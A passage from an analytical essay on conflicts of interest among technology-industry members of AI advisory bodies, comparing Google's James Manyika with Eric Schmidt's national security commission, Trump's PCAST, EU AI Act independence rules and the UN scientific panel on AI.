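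The commission held its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July. That week, civil society groups and academics published the *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). Eleven individuals and 37 organisations are listed as signatories, though one organisation seems to appear twice. The organisations included ECNL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Digital Rights Foundation, whose executive director, Nighat Dad, had served with Manyika on the UN advisory body.

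The signatories welcomed the ITU's work on AI and called governments and industry "indispensable participants", but they were concerned that civil society and academics seemed to have no real part in the commission, as members or in running it. They appealed to the ITU's history as one of the agencies responsible for carrying on the work of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit of the early 2000s that gave civil society and academics a recognised part in internet policy. They wrote that international bodies too often invite such groups to observe, or to comment once others have set the priorities.

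They asked the ITU to open the commission to independent civil society and academic participants, and to create a regular way for civil society experts to inform its work. They also asked the ITU to explain how the commission relates to the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They did not mention Manyika or object to any other individual member.

They also did not accuse anyone of capture, which would have been premature because the commission had only just met and had given no advice to judge. But the membership matters because of what the commission plans to discuss. The ITU's *About the Commission* lists the "appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI among the AI for Good Global Commission's subjects. Companies that could face such intervention are well represented in that discussion, while the people their products affect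 are not. This kind of imbalance makes it easier for companies to set the agenda.

The ITU appears not to have replied publicly to the letter, although its own publications touch on some of the requests. In late June, before the letter, the same web page already listed civil society among the groups that the commission brings together. The signatories evidently did not accept that description. ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026), published on 10 July, mentions civil society among the more than 12,000 participants in the week's events, but not as members of the commission.

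The ITU's *Strategic Overview* of the AI for Good Global Commission states that the commission will "complement" the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but does not explain how they will divide the work. By August, the commission had announced on its website that "New Commissioners are set to join" and would widen the range of "stakeholder perspectives". The ITU did not connect the announcement to the letter or promise that any of the new seats would go to civil society or academics.

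## Other industry advisers and stricter rules on independence

Other advisers from the technology industry have drawn far more criticism than Manyika. Their cases can be compared with his on the adviser's private interest, public post and disclosures, and on who objected.

### Eric Schmidt's commission

Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive until 2011 and later held other senior roles there. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress and the President. Until 2020 he also led the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon.

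Schmidt was investing in AI companies at the time. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he had put money into Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to help companies manage freight, about five months after his appointment to the commission. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rules. He had disclosed the investment to the government, but nobody had publicly connected it with his advisory work before CNBC's report.

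Two months later Elizabeth Warren (2022), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary about Schmidt's interests. Most of her examples concerned his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors. She wrote, citing the news site Protocol, that the firm had backed companies with multimillion-dollar federal contracts, and that some of the investments and contracts dated from his time as chair. One of these companies, Rebellion Defense, stood to receive up to $950 million from the Air Force.

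Schmidt's commission had meanwhile recommended doubling federal spending on AI research, to $32 billion a year by 2026. He and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies, which Warren called "a clear conflict of interest". She asked whether he had received any waivers from ethics rules, and whether anyone had advised him to sell his stake in Beacon or recuse himself.

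*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reported that Schmidt gave the government a 38-page financial disclosure when he joined the commission, far longer than those of the other members. Winters was a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had requested the commission's records. The government withheld all 38 pages. EPIC also had to sue before a court ordered the commission to open its meetings and records to the public. Ethics officials could have caught a problem from the disclosure, but outsiders had no way to check whether they had looked for one.

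None of this proves that Schmidt's investments shaped the commission's advice. Many people with no investments in AI also wanted the United States to spend more on the technology to stay ahead of China. Some of his interests may also have conflicted with each other. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* described business connections he had pursued with the Chinese industry while warning the public about China's use of AI.

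Manyika's case is milder than Schmidt's in most respects. Nobody has reported that he held stakes in companies that won government contracts while he advised on AI. Schmidt said his commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion", and neither NAIAC nor the UN advisory body appears to have influenced spending on anything like that scale. Manyika's job title also made his main interest plain, whereas reporters had to connect Schmidt's investments with his public work.

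Manyika's conflict was harder to remove than an investor's, though. An investor can sell shares or stand aside when a particular company comes up, but Manyika worked for Google and explained its views on regulation to politicians, so he would have had to give up one of his roles. The UN also asked less of him than the American government asked of Schmidt, since its terms of reference did not require a declaration of interests.

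### The President's science and technology council

In March 2026 President Trump appointed the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists them by name only. They include Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The council may have up to 24 members, so its balance could still change.

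All but one of the 13 are technology executives, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*. The exception is John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2025. Academics held 7 of the 13 seats on the council in Trump's first term, and 19 of 28 under President Biden, not counting the chairs.

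The members have a great deal at stake. *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on the US government, examined their interests one by one. It put Brin's fortune at about $264 billion and noted that he had returned to Google in 2023 to work on AI. Zuckerberg's company had announced plans to spend $600 billion in the United States over three years, mainly on data centres. Nvidia had agreed to give the US Treasury a quarter of its revenue from selling one type of AI chip in China, in return for export licences. If the council advised on export controls, its advice would bear on whether Nvidia could make those sales.

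Much less is public about what the members have declared. The Revolving Door Project mentions a financial disclosure only for Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The New York Times counted 708 investments in technology companies in his disclosure, including 449 in AI.

The Revolving Door Project objected that the council allows executives to lobby the President without hiring lobbyists. It overstated its case when it wrote that the members lacked technical expertise, because three of the chief executives have MIT doctorates in engineering or physics. Vaughan Cooper, a biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that the council included no biologists. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Nature that the council's membership has historically reflected each president's priorities.

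For executives with Huang's access, a seat on the council may also matter less than it seems, and is probably more a sign of influence than a source of it. Huang told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the administration was available "every single time I called". By contrast, Sunil (2026) reported in *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* that the administration cancelled the council's meeting planned for 6 November 2026, then listed a new date and withdrew it. The council was to use the meeting to advise a new White House task force on AI, which had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

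Manyika's case is milder than this one as well. He and Brin both have an interest in the same company, but Brin, a founder, has a fortune at stake. Manyika also served alongside many more people from outside industry. Technology companies employed 12 of NAIAC's first 27 members and five of the UN body's 39, while executives hold 12 of the council's first 13 seats.

However, Manyika helped to lead both of his advisory bodies, whereas Brin, Huang and Zuckerberg are ordinary members of theirs. The UN also presented his advice as that of an independent individual. But most people would recognize that Huang is not a neutral expert on chips, and can discount his advice accordingly.

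Taylor (2026) found in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that past councils had mostly drawn their industry members from heads of research and chief technology officers. In Trump's first term, only two of the seven industry members were chief executives. People in technical jobs know how their companies' systems work and are less likely to be responsible for the company's political position. Manyika fits that description only partly, because he ran a research division but was also one of Google's main voices on AI policy.

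### What the EU requires

When the European Commission set up an expert group on AI in 2018, it separated members who served in a personal capacity, and had to declare their interests, from members who represented an interest. Company employees could take part, but their role was clear. American law makes a similar distinction for federal advisers. In 2023 the UN appointed all the members of its advisory body in a personal capacity but did not require them to declare their interests, although much of the credibility of serving in a personal capacity comes from that requirement.

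The EU set stricter rules for the scientific panel it created under the AI Act, its main law on AI. The panel advises the Commission and national authorities on general-purpose models, the kind that Google, OpenAI and others build. Its members also serve in a personal capacity, but they must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. According to Springlex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rules, members may not work for a provider throughout their term or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

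Those last words could mean that any such job or contract compromises an expert, or that only significant ones do. On the looser reading, a professor who had once agreed to give a paid lecture at a technology company might still qualify, but a senior vice president of Google would be excluded on either reading.

Experts must also declare any interest that people might reasonably think compromises their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They must update the declaration when something changes, and the Commission's AI Office can dismiss those who do not comply. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, adds that the declarations should be public, but Article 10 requires experts only to make them.

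The AI Act also created an advisory forum in which companies can take part. The European Commission chose its 174 members from civil society, academia and industry after receiving more than 700 applications. Members serve for two years, with one possible renewal, and elect their own co-chairs. They give opinions and technical advice when the Commission or the board of member states asks for them. Someone in Manyika's position could therefore join the forum, and perhaps even co-chair it, but the forum is clearly not a panel of independent experts.

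### The UN's scientific panel

The scientific panel that the UN advisory body proposed now exists and, like the advisory body, has faced questions about its independence. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown that it was independent. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's first report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not include the amounts or conditions of their funding. It also contained no declarations of interest for individual members.

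Tucker and colleagues added that this was "not evidence of capture" and that they did not doubt the members' integrity. They objected that the public had to take the panel's independence on trust. They were as concerned about governments as about companies, because member states appoint the panel. Virginia Dignum, one of the team, had served on the UN advisory body with Manyika, and the article disclosed this. Their criticism applies at least as well to that body.

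Other international organisations show that such rules are workable. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. Experts on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change file their disclosures in confidence, and a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN panel to publish a full declaration for every member. They also asked for rules on recusal and a committee to manage conflicts, since publishing a list does not by itself limit influence.

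Warren had called for something similar in the United States. In her letter about Schmidt, she promoted a bill that would have required federal agencies to publish ethics and recusal information for their advisory committee members. Under such a rule, the public would have known more about both Schmidt and Manyika without either having to give up his seat.

### What it costs to exclude companies

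Barring company employees from an advisory body goes much further than asking them to declare their interests, and it has two main drawbacks. The body may lose access to information that only the companies have, and the companies may be less willing to follow its advice.

A strict ban could cause a serious loss of knowledge. It removes some of the best-qualified candidates, because many of the people who have built the largest models work for the companies that sell them. Someone who has tested such models may also be better at spotting a flattering result than a professor who has only read about the tests.

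A body with independent members can still rely on companies for evidence. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the UN's scientific panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, but then based many of its own claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers and people close to them. A panel that uses such evidence needs someone who can judge it.

Appointing a company employee to a panel does not guarantee that the panel will learn what the company knows. Executives usually owe their employers confidentiality and have little reason to volunteer embarrassing results. A panel can often learn just as much by calling company staff to testify, which also makes it clear that the evidence comes from the company.

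The argument about cooperation is harder to reconcile with the defence of Manyika. Companies may well be readier to follow advice that their own people helped to write, but if Manyika served purely in a personal capacity, as the UN maintained, his agreement did not commit Google to anything. The more his membership helped to secure Google's cooperation, the less independent he looks. A more modest version of the argument is compatible with his serving in a personal capacity, since he could recommend the UN body's conclusions to Google's other executives with more conviction because he had helped to reach them.

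The less legal power a public body has, the more it needs companies' goodwill. The EU can safely keep companies off its scientific panel because the AI Act binds them whether or not they like the panel's advice. The Act also lets the Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, so it need not rely on a friendly insider. The UN advisory body had no such powers. Companies could ignore its report, and governments had only limited means of making them cooperate, so excluding companies would have hurt the UN more.

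Separate bodies for experts and stakeholders address much of this problem. The EU's forum gives companies a formal way to say that a rule is unworkable or that a panel has misunderstood the technology, while the people who assess the risks do not work for those companies. This arrangement is less effective at getting companies to cooperate, since they may care less about a 174-member forum than about a small panel that helps set the agenda. It also does nothing about experts who share the industry's outlook without taking its money. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the UN panel's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risks matched the research agendas of some of its best-known members, and a ban on company employees would not have changed that.

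The UN has since moved towards a similar division, in which the scientific panel assesses evidence and governments and other groups hold discussions in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Members of the advisory body had both assessed what AI could do and worked out what governments, companies and campaigners might accept, which made it difficult to say whether a Google executive was there as an expert or as a stakeholder. The UN could have avoided much of that confusion by choosing both co-chairs from outside the industry and taking evidence and comments on drafts from Manyika and the other company employees as declared representatives. Google could still have given its views, though it might have felt less bound to support the result.
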